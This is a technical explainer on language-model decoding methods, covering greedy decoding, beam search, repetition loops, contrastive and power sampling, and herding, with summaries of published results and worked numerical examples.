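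The second claim depends on the task. If a question has one short correct answer, the mode may well be that answer. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) compared probability with usefulness on tasks that included translation, extracting facts from text and generating non-toxic text. Where the training data and the goal matched the use, probability strongly predicted usefulness, and the paper recommends beam search. It also gives a hypothetical example where this fails. A model from before Joe Biden's presidency is asked for the shortest first name of a US president. Greedy decoding returns "James" because its first token is the most likely. Beam search finds the mode, "John". The correct answer is "Joe", which no search for the most probable answer would return.

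### Empty translations

In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne ran their exact search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German translation model. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty, containing only an end token. In the table below, BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one (higher is better), and a search error is a sentence for which the search missed the most probable translation.

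| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search produced usable translations only because it often failed to find the model's most probable translation. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed that translation for 53.6% of sentences, and wider beams made the translations too short. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that BLEU peaks at a beam width of 10.

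Short outputs tend to have a higher total probability because every token multiplies the total by a number below 1. If a good 30-token translation has an average probability of 0.7 per token, its total is 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002. An empty translation is more probable than that even if the end token has a probability of only 0.0001 at the first step. The effect should be stronger for longer sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for nearly all sentences above 40 tokens.

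Stahlberg and Byrne then corrected for length on the roughly half of sentences where this was feasible. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its number of tokens raised the exact search's BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4, still below plain beam search at 37.0. Forcing the exact search to match the length of the human translation raised it to 37.9. So most of the loss in translation quality came from comparing outputs of different lengths, and the most probable translation of the right length scored well.

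### Loops in open-ended text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured repetition in open-ended writing in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Perplexity here is calculated with GPT-2 Large itself, so it measures how predictable the text is to that model.

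| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k (k = 40) at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p (p = 0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Beam search looks better than greedy decoding in the last column partly because wider beams produce shorter texts. At widths of 64 and above, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt, the equivalent of an empty translation. Pure sampling rarely produced loops but often produced nonsense. The top-k row shows that randomness doesn't prevent loops if the distribution is sharp enough.

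Human text was far less probable per token than the text beam search found. A more thorough search would therefore move further away from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language itself, since people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models with the same training objective wouldn't fix it. Beam search remained standard in translation for years, but according to Aboulalaâ, conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned it by 2026.

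### How a loop forms

The coin example explains why greedy decoding produces predictable text, but not why the text repeats the same sentence over and over. That repetition requires the model's probabilities to change as the text grows.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed it to a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. After one earlier occurrence of the sentence, more than 90% of tokens had become more probable. Token probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose faster and higher in sentences that were more likely to begin with.

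In one example, greedy decoding writes "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." This sentence is probable because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. The next sentence can plausibly begin with "The South Crater" as well. Once it does, the context contains an earlier sentence with the same opening, so copying the rest of that sentence becomes more probable. Each completed copy adds another match to the context. Greedy decoding never leaves this loop, because the repeated token only needs to rank first at each step.

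A random sampler can leave a repetitive loop at any token. If each token in a 15-token sentence has a 90% chance of being repeated, the sampler repeats the whole sentence only 21% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so 86% of the time, so a sampler can also keep repeating itself once a loop is well established. Sampling reaches that point less often than always taking the most probable token does, partly because the sentences it produces are less probable and reinforce themselves less.

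Holtzman and colleagues saw the same feedback for nearly every phrase they tried, whatever its length. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found it in models of up to 30 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models. Some current reasoning models still get stuck repeating text.

Greedy decoding with a fixed context window must also repeat itself eventually if it never stops. Each token depends only on the last L tokens, so if the same L tokens recur, the text continues exactly as it did before. Since the number of possible windows is finite, one must eventually recur. But that number is astronomically large, so this can't account for loops within 200 tokens.

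### Text that never ends

Output caught in a loop may never stop. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that decoding can produce endless text even if the model itself gives such text a probability of zero. The proof covers any decoding rule that excludes at least one token at every step, including greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p.

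A language model can rank the end token last at every step but never give it less than some fixed probability. For example, a model might give token A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and the end token 0.1 at every step. Under ancestral sampling, the chance that the text is still going after t tokens is 0.9ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero, so every text eventually ends. Greedy decoding writes A forever. Top-k with k = 2 and top-p at 0.9 both exclude the end token, so they never stop either. Beam search with a width of 2 also never stops, because adding A or B to any draft always scores higher than ending it.

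This model's most probable output is the empty one, with probability 0.1, because every other output has a probability of at most 0.05. Exact search would therefore return the empty output, and greedy decoding would never finish. Ancestral sampling from the same probabilities has neither problem.

The theorem shows only that such models exist. To test whether the problem occurs in practice, Welleck and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on Wikipedia text and generated up to 1,500 tokens from each prompt, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. Greedy decoding reached the limit without ending the text on 12.35% of prompts with one type of network and 1.53% with another, while ancestral sampling never did. With a small GPT-2 and a limit of 500 tokens, greedy decoding reached the limit 37.91% of the time, though some of those texts might have ended later.

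Always keeping the end token among the candidates prevents endless text in top-k and top-p sampling, but greedy decoding needs a change to the model. Welleck and colleagues built a model in which the probability of the end token rises with every token generated, so it must eventually become the most probable. With this change, every text GPT-2 generated came to an end, but its perplexity on human text worsened from 20.92 to 27.25. The texts could also still be repetitive. One contains "of the Order" or "of the Republic" more than a dozen times before it stops.

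### Repairs that stay deterministic

If the trouble is that the top-ranked token is often a repeat, a rule can penalise repeats and still choose without randomness. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, proposed contrastive search, which considers the k most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest

(1 − α) × P(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − α × maxⱼ s(hᵥ, hⱼ)

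Here hᵥ is the network's internal representation of the candidate v in its context, and hⱼ is that of an earlier token. The function s is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The penalty depends only on the most similar earlier token, and α sets its weight. When α = 0, the method is the same as greedy decoding.

Suppose contrastive search is choosing between two candidate tokens, with α set to 0.6. The first would continue a loop, and has a probability of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier token. The second is new, with a probability of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.50. The first scores 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.95 = −0.33, and the second scores 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.50 = −0.20. Contrastive search therefore chooses the second, although it is less than half as probable.

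The method did poorly at first on the smallest GPT-2, where the representations of different tokens were so alike (similarities above 0.95) that the penalty was nearly the same for every candidate. Su and colleagues argued that this similarity was an underlying cause of repetition in general, and added a training objective to make the representations less alike. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, checked 38 models and found the problem in only two, the small and medium English GPT-2. The table gives diversity scores from both papers, where 1 means no repeated runs of two, three or four tokens within a text.

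| Model | Greedy | Contrastive search | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ordinary training | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 small, representations spread out | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 Large, as released | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

GPT-2 Large has no crowding and still loops under greedy decoding, so crowding is probably not the general cause of repetition. Crowding does explain when contrastive search works. Human raters in the first paper preferred contrastive search text to top-p text from the same retrained model, scoring it 3.25 against 2.96 for coherence and 3.57 against 3.34 for fluency.

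Contrastive search does less well on MAUVE, which compares a collection of texts with human writing. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) reports that it scores 78 on Wikipedia text, against 87 for top-p and 91 for contrastive decoding, a rival method that favours tokens to which a large model gives much more probability than a small one does. Yet four raters preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding in 65 to 68.5% of comparisons, and Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE doesn't reflect human preferences. But the raters judged one pair of texts at a time, so both results could be right. Each text may read well even if the collection looks less like human writing. Su and Xu's measure of coherence, a text's average log-probability under another model, has the same flaw as generative perplexity, in that looping greedy text gets the best score.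 Yixuan Su, who devised contrastive search with colleagues, is the first author of all three papers.

Diverse beam search addresses a different kind of repetition, the similarity between drafts. Ordinary beam search often produces k drafts that differ by a word or two. Diverse beam search divides the drafts into groups and, at each step, subtracts a penalty from the score of any token that an earlier group has just chosen. In the toy model's first step, the first group chooses A. With a penalty of 0.5, the second group's score for A falls from −0.511 to −1.011, below B's −0.916, so it starts with B. This penalty doesn't stop a single draft from repeating itself, and Holtzman and colleagues note that such methods still need a suitable underlying decoding rule.

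Minimum Bayes risk selection gives up on the mode altogether. Aboulalaâ describes choosing an output as a decision problem with its own loss function, separate from the model. Minimum Bayes risk selection takes this literally. It draws a pool S of N random outputs and returns the one most similar, on average, to the rest:

argmax_{y ∈ S} (1/N) Σ_{y′ ∈ S} u(y, y′)

The function u measures similarity and depends on the task. If the pool contains the toy outputs in their exact proportions and u is the share of positions that match, AA scores 0.645, BA 0.545, AB 0.455 and BB 0.355, so the method returns AA rather than the mode, BA. If u counts only identical outputs, the method returns BA. Self-consistency works the same way, with u equal to 1 when two final answers agree.

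An empty translation would not be selected here, even if it were the most probable output, because it resembles none of the other candidates. The method requires generating N candidates and making about N² comparisons. Only the selection is deterministic, so a new pool of candidates can give a different result.

### Is the model at fault, or the rule?

None of these repairs changes the model's probabilities. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argue that the probabilities are the problem. Standard training rewards a model for the probability it gives to the next token of a human text. The reward depends little on which token ranks first, and not at all on how the model continues its own output.

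Their evidence includes a test in which the context was always human text, so no loop could build up. The model's top-ranked token had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because top-ranked predictions are more repetitive than reality even when every probability is right. A perfect model of the biased coin, for example, would predict heads 100% of the time, although only 90% of throws are heads.

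The retraining results are more persuasive. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

−log P(xₜ) − α Σ_{c ∈ C} log(1 − P(c))

The set C contains the tokens that have already appeared, except the correct next token. The penalty is close to zero when the model gives them little probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. In a second stage, the model writes its own continuations, and the penalty applies to tokens in repeated phrases. When Su and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, the share of repeated four-token runs in greedy text fell from 62% to 8%, compared with 0.3% in human text. Perplexity on human text rose from 24.3 to 28.6. In the original paper, human raters preferred text from the retrained model using beam search to text from the ordinary model using top-p sampling.

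Xu and colleagues targeted the feedback loop by training a model on sentences repeated until they filled its context, with a loss that is lowest when each copy is less probable than the one before by a fixed factor. They report much less repetition and no worse perplexity. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) found that empty translations also nearly disappeared after training changes such as dropping label smoothing. This common technique trains a model to leave some probability on wrong tokens, which would include an end-of-text token that comes too early.

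In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on 2,000 short passages of fiction until the models had almost memorised them. Greedy decoding then produced much better text, even though overfitting like this is normally a mistake. Raters compared the models' 224-token continuations with the human originals, and the table shows how often they liked the model's version at least as much.

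| Model | Greedy | Top-p | Greedy after hyperfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | not tested | 52.4% |

Fewer than 2% of texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the fiction, and blocking such copying barely changed the ratings, so the models weren't simply reproducing it. The comparison with sampling is less reliable, because the top-p runs also used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-k limit of 50. Holtzman and colleagues had found that a similar combination caused loops, so a sampler that favoured likely tokens less strongly might have done better.

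Hyperfitting shows that greedy decoding doesn't have to loop. It improved the choice of first-ranked token but made the probabilities a far worse description of human text, raising Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on the test texts from 13 to 103. It therefore doesn't show that the original probabilities were wrong. Li and colleagues found that a hyperfitted TinyLlama had the same top choice as the original only 57% of the time. In a sample of 256 steps, 13% of its choices ranked below the original's top ten. When they added a fixed bonus to the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most, it only damaged the text, so which tokens hyperfitting promotes must depend on context.

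The new ranking depends partly on the order of the training passages. When Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted the same model on the same passages in a different order, it often ranked a different token first.

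## What does greedy decoding gain or lose against sampling in current models?

### Accuracy on a single answer

Greedy decoding did well in early comparisons on general-purpose models. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) tested several models on seven common benchmarks and found that greedy decoding usually beat sampling. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the ranking of decoding rules depended on the task and on the model's size, alignment training and weight precision. Some rules also needed extensive tuning to reach their best scores.

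Greedy decoding and sampling score closer together in newer results on mathematics. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested three small base models, which are trained to predict text but have no further training in reasoning. They averaged eight sampling runs at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, but ran greedy decoding only once. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and AIME is a harder American school competition with 30 problems a year.

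| Test | Model | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B | 71.8% | 71.1% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3 8B | 74.6% | 76.0% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B | 46.8% | 46.2% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3 4B | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3 8B | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 4B | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 8B | 23.3% | 20.8% |

Greedy decoding and sampling score almost the same on MATH-500. Greedy decoding looks better on AIME, but its largest lead, 6.7 points, is a difference of two problems. When the researchers sampled the 4B model again, with 16 answers per problem, its sampled score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 12.5%.

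The temperature makes a much bigger difference. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compared sampling from a model's unmodified probabilities with sampling at a low temperature. HumanEval has 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and GPQA has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval 2.0 covers general requests, such as film reviews and emails, and its score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 Turbo prefers to its own, adjusted for length.

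| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, unmodified | Qwen2.5 7B, low temperature | Phi-3.5-mini, unmodified | Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 40.0 | 47.8 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 21.3 | 58.5 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.05 | 5.29 | 14.82 | 18.15 |

Lowering the temperature helped greatly with mathematics and code, slightly with science questions, and inconsistently with general requests. The unmodified Qwen scores need some caution because the paper gives a second model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, exactly the same scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.

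Greedy decoding does worse than sampling at creative writing, as Carlsson and colleagues' ratings of story continuations showed. Sampling can pick a wrong token in a calculation, where often only one is correct, but a story has many good next words.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several random answers to a problem and training makes the successful ones more probable. This improves the average sampled answer but doesn't directly test the greedy one. A repetitive loop is also more likely to start somewhere in a long working. In the AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues, answers averaged 3,248 tokens from the 4B base model and 6,504 after reinforcement learning.

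Some developers advise users against greedy decoding. In its model card for Qwen3 (2025), Alibaba recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for reasoning, and tells users not to use greedy decoding because it can lower performance and cause endless repetition. In its model card for R1 (2025), DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, also to prevent endless repetition. For its later V3.2 model, it recommends 1.0. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it fixed the temperature at 1, so users could not change it.

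Reinforcement learning has already sharpened the distribution in these models, so sampling at a temperature of 1 is less random than it would be in their base models. Karan and Du found that a model trained this way produced answers concentrated among those most likely under the base model. Zhang and colleagues found that sixteen answers to the same problem had an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model, but only 3.2 after reinforcement learning, when nearly all began "Alright, I have this problem".

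### Selective sampling

A decoding rule can also be greedy at some positions and random at others. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective sampling, which takes the most probable token where a random choice is likely to spoil the answer and samples at a high temperature elsewhere. In one example, a model adding up the cost of sports gear has written "So the cleats cost". The greedy token, 20, leads to the correct total of 115, while sampling 30 leads to 105.

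They define the sampling risk of a partly written answer x as

risk(x) = R(x) − E_{v ~ p} [R(x, v)]

R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from that point reaches the correct final answer, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result after drawing the next token v at random and finishing greedily. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second leads to a wrong answer. Greedy decoding picks the first token and answers correctly, so the risk is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

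Troshin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this, because calculating it directly requires knowing the correct answer. To get training data, they took problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved with greedy decoding, tried the most probable next tokens at up to 300 positions in each answer, and completed each version greedily to see whether it was still correct. About 500 problems were enough to train the classifier, which adds little delay because it is a linear function of the model's internal state.

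They then generated 25 answers per problem at a range of temperatures and plotted accuracy against the variety of wording among the correct answers. The table gives the area under that curve, where higher is better. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and GSM-Symbolic is a variant built from templates.

| Method | Prealgebra | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sampling | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
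| Min-p | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Temperature adjusted by entropy | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Top-p | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

At a temperature of 1, selective sampling decoded greedily at about 2% of positions on GSM8K, 10% on GSM-Symbolic and 37% on prealgebra. It only slightly outperformed min-p at temperatures of 0.5 and below, but its lead grew with temperature. It is therefore mainly useful for allowing high temperatures on problems where they would otherwise ruin the answers.

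The entropy-based method did worse because entropy alone doesn't distinguish uncertainty about a number from a choice among several good phrasings. The trained classifier can partly distinguish them, but it was trained only on answers that greedy decoding got right. The measured risk could therefore never be negative, and the training data had no examples in which a random choice corrects an answer that greedy decoding would get wrong. Each classifier also works with only one model, and training it requires problems whose answers a program can check.

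### Power sampling

Karan and Du's main proposal, power sampling, sharpens the distribution over complete outputs. It raises the probability of every complete output to a power α and rescales:

P_α(x) = P(x)^α / Σ_y P(y)^α

A temperature of 1/α uses the same exponent but applies it to one token at a time. The two methods give very different results in the toy model when α = 4:

| Output | Model's probability | Temperature 0.25 at each token | Power sampling, α = 4 |
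|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.33 | 0.577 | 0.349 |
| AB | 0.27 | 0.258 | 0.156 |
| BA | 0.36 | 0.165 | 0.494 |
| BB | 0.04 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The difference arises at the first token. A low temperature adds up the probabilities of all the outputs that start with a token, then applies the exponent. Power sampling applies the exponent to each output first, then adds:

- Low temperature: A gets (0.33 + 0.27)⁴ = 0.1296 and B gets (0.36 + 0.04)⁴ = 0.0256, so A has an 84% chance.
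- Power sampling: A gets 0.33⁴ + 0.27⁴ = 0.0172 and B gets 0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴ = 0.0168, so A has a 51% chance.

A is the more likely first token, but its probability is split between two middling outputs, while nearly all of B's goes to one good output, BA. As α grows, power sampling approaches BA, the most likely full output, whereas lowering the temperature moves sampling toward the greedy output, AA.

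A real model has far too many outputs to list, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution without calculating its total. The program writes a draft, picks a position at random, rewrites everything from there on, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the unmodified model does the rewriting, the probability of keeping it is

min(1, (P(new) / P(old))^(α−1))

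The exponent is α − 1 because the model already proposes likely texts more often. In the toy model with α = 4, the program always accepts a change from AA to BA but accepts the reverse only 77% of the time. After enough rounds, the outputs follow the power distribution.

In practice, the program adds up to 192 tokens at a time and attempts ten rewrites after each addition, so it only approximates that distribution. It proposes rewrites at a low temperature and adjusts the acceptance rule to match. For answers averaging 679 tokens, it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as usual. The multiple grows with the length of the answer, and by the same formula, a 6,500-token answer built in blocks of 512 tokens would take about 32 times as many.

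Power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The gains were 3.0 to 7.8 percentage points on MATH-500 and 6.1 to 14.7 on HumanEval. On HumanEval it also beat versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning. But that training used only mathematics problems and lowered Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so those versions were a weak baseline on this test. On MATH-500, power sampling scored 3.4 to 3.7 points below reinforcement learning for the two Qwen models.

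Karan and Du didn't report results for greedy decoding, but Zhang and colleagues did when they tested power sampling on their own models. Power sampling beat greedy decoding by 1.7 to 3.9 points on MATH-500, but on AIME it scored lower in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. Compared with ordinary sampling, it increased the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share that reached no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Power sampling is still random, so randomness alone doesn't prevent loops when the method favours highly probable sequences.

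The two papers also report different results on variety. Karan and Du found that power sampling solved more MATH-500 problems than ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts, though the gap closed when the number of attempts was large. Zhang and colleagues found that the 4B Qwen3 model, given eight attempts per problem, solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Different models and baselines may explain the discrepancy, since Zhang and colleagues drew their ordinary samples from an already sharpened distribution.

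Several methods try to reduce the computation that power sampling requires. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds a group of drafts in parallel, one token at a time, instead of repeatedly rewriting one draft. It was 7 to 40 times faster than the original method and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting around positions where the model is uncertain, because rewriting from a position where it is nearly certain usually wastes computation. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) also chooses where to restart. Zhang and colleagues similarly restricted rewriting to positions selected by a classifier, but found no improvement on AIME.

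Faster sampling doesn't help if the most probable answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite other 2026 work that found sharpening can make majority voting less accurate. This fits the earlier voting example, where the correct answer had a 20% chance and one wrong answer had 30%. Sharpening the distribution over those answers would widen the wrong answer's lead.

### Does sharpening or determinism improve accuracy?

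The average accuracy of single answers depends only on how often each answer appears, so a deterministic rule that produces every complete answer exactly as often as random sampling also matches sampling's average accuracy. If greedy decoding scores higher than sampling, it is because greedy decoding changes how often each answer appears.

Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature seems to come before decoding becomes fully deterministic. In Karan and Du's tests, sampling at a lower temperature raised MATH-500 scores by 8 to 19 points. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, going from a temperature of 0.6 to greedy decoding changed MATH-500 scores by between −1.4 and +0.7 points. The two sets of tests used different models, so the sizes of these changes aren't directly comparable. Power sampling, which is also random, scored higher than greedy decoding on MATH-500.

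Zhang and colleagues also measured what a model gains from greedy decoding at selected positions. They ran the 4B base model alongside its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning and found that the two had different top choices at about 4% of the tokens. At those positions they replaced the random draw with a fixed choice, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. The table gives the average accuracy on 120 AIME problems.

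| How the model generates its answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 10.0% |
| Forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's top choice where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top choice where the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model, ordinary sampling | 19.3% |

Every answer in the fourth row also began with "Alright", so the middle three rows share an opening. Removing the random draw at the disputed positions added 1.5 points. Using the trained model's token there instead of the base model's added another 3.7, so the choice of token mattered more than making the choice deterministic.

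Sampling at the other 96% of positions also preserved variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. But the mixed method has to run both models at every step, so it is a research tool rather than a way to improve a base model with little compute.

### Can one greedy answer represent a model?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that testing a model with a single greedy answer misrepresents both its abilities and its risks. A language model assigns probabilities to many answers, and greedy decoding shows only one of them. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model would usually be right when sampled, nor does a safe one show how often it would produce something dangerous.

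The argument about risk rests on a simple formula. If each random answer to a prompt has a probability q of being harmful, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is harmful is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each sampled answer has a probability q = 0.01 of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k = 16 independent samples is about 15%. A test that uses greedy decoding on the same prompt may well find no harm. Chatbots often have a button that regenerates an answer, so a user who wants a harmful one can keep trying.

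Greedy decoding can also understate a model's ability. A model might give the correct label for a sentence in 60% of samples but the wrong one under greedy decoding, for instance because the wrong answer starts with a more likely token. A majority vote over nine samples would then be correct 73% of the time.

Both calculations are sound, but they don't show how often these situations occur in real models. Joshi and colleagues present extensive results on this, including the following:

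| Model | Reasoning accuracy, greedy | At least one of 16 samples correct | Harmful answers to attack prompts, greedy | At least one of 8 samples harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | 3% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 73% | 6% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 64% | 72% | 13% | 40% |

These figures can't be treated as measurements. The reasoning table's values are labeled "simulated" in its caption, the safety table's caption mentions "our simulations", and one accuracy chart is labeled "Placeholder". The list of tested models includes a "LLaMA-3 7B", but Meta released Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The paper gives a range of 0.89 to 0.96 for the 8B model's robustness scores, but lists two of the four as 0.80 and 0.86.

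Even if the numbers were real, the comparisons would be unfair. They compare one greedy answer with a vote among 10 or 16 samples, or with 16 samples that count as a success if any one is correct. This mixes the effect of randomness with the effect of having more attempts. In a test of writing summaries to specification, the program generated eight candidates and chose between them using the same scores that were later used to judge success, one of which required a human reference summary that a real user wouldn't have. Joshi and colleagues describe the right control, a single random sample, but omit it from their table of results for this test.

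Better evidence for part of their case comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The 4B base model solved 10% of the AIME problems per attempt on average, but solved 30% at least once in 16 attempts. A single answer to each problem, whether greedy or sampled, would not show this gap.

The case for deterministic testing starts from the distinction between repeatable computation and greedy decoding, which Joshi and colleagues draw in *Stochastic CHAOS* but don't apply consistently. Their main target is Thinking Machines Lab's work on making a server return identical results, which doesn't require greedy decoding. With consistent arithmetic and a seed for each request, a tester can draw 16 different random answers and reproduce all of them later. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is necessary for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for some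 forms of reinforcement learning.

Greedy testing is also appropriate when the product uses greedy decoding. If a system always returns the greedy answer, a harmful answer that appears in 1% of random samples may never reach a user who sends that exact prompt. Small changes to the prompt can still produce a different greedy answer, so a tester should vary the wording instead of the seed. A greedy test needs only one answer per prompt, so the tester can cover more prompts with the same number of answers.

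A product that samples should be tested with sampling, at the same settings. But a tester who draws only a few samples can easily miss rare harms. If 1% of answers to a prompt are harmful, a tester who draws 16 samples has an 85% chance of seeing no harmful answer, and would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

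## Can a deterministic rule reproduce the model's probabilities?

### How herding chooses

Greedy decoding uses only the ranking of the tokens, so it treats a leading token with a probability of 0.6 exactly like one with 0.99. Herding makes no random draws either, but its choices depend on the probabilities themselves. It keeps one number for each option, called a weight, which records how far that option has fallen behind its share. At each step it adds the probabilities to the weights and chooses the option with the highest score:

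xₜ = argmaxᵢ (wᵢ + pᵢ)

Each option's score then becomes its new weight, except that herding subtracts 1 from the option it has just chosen. With probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and both weights starting at zero, the first five steps are:

| Step | Scores (A, B) | Choice | New weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | A | −0.4, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | B | 0.2, −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.2 | A | −0.2, 0.2 |
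| 4 | 0.4, 0.6 | B | 0.4, −0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0, 0.0 | A | 0, 0 |

The five choices contain exactly three As, which happens only 35% of the time with five random draws. The weights return to zero after the fifth step, so the same five choices repeat forever.

Gumbel-max sampling and herding both add a term to each option's score and choose the option with the largest total. Gumbel-max sampling adds fresh noise to the log-probabilities, while herding adds a record of its own past choices to the probabilities. Chen and Welling (2016) draw the same comparison in *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics*.

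Welling (2009), in *Herding Dynamical Weights to Learn*, introduced the method for a different problem. An investor might know how likely each pair of companies is to default together, and want to know how likely it is that ten default at once. The usual approach fits a probability model to the known figures and then draws random samples from it, and both stages can be slow. Herding skips the model and turns the known averages directly into a sequence of artificial cases that reproduce them:

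sₜ = argmaxₛ Σₐ wₐ φₐ(s), then wₐ ← wₐ + φ̄ₐ − φₐ(sₜ)

Each φₐ is a feature of a case, such as whether two particular companies both default, and φ̄ₐ is its known average. When choosing tokens, each case is a token and there is one feature per token, equal to 1 for that token and 0 for any other, so the averages are the token probabilities.

Welling's version picks the largest weight, then adds the probabilities. If the probabilities never change, it makes the same choices as the rule above would with different starting weights. In a text generator, the probabilities change at every step, so Welling's version would choose each token without using the model's latest prediction. Suzuki and colleagues therefore add the current probabilities before choosing.

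### Why its frequencies converge faster

The proof that herding matches the average probabilities has two parts. At each step, option i's weight changes by pᵢ − 1 if herding chooses it and by pᵢ if not. Adding up these changes over T steps cancels all the intermediate weights (a telescoping sum). If nᵢ is the number of times herding chose option i, what remains is

wᵢ(T) − wᵢ(0) = Σₜ pᵢ(t) − nᵢ

Dividing by T gives the gap between the average probability and the frequency:

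(1/T) Σₜ pᵢ(t) − nᵢ/T = (wᵢ(T) − wᵢ(0)) / T

If the weights stay within fixed limits, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

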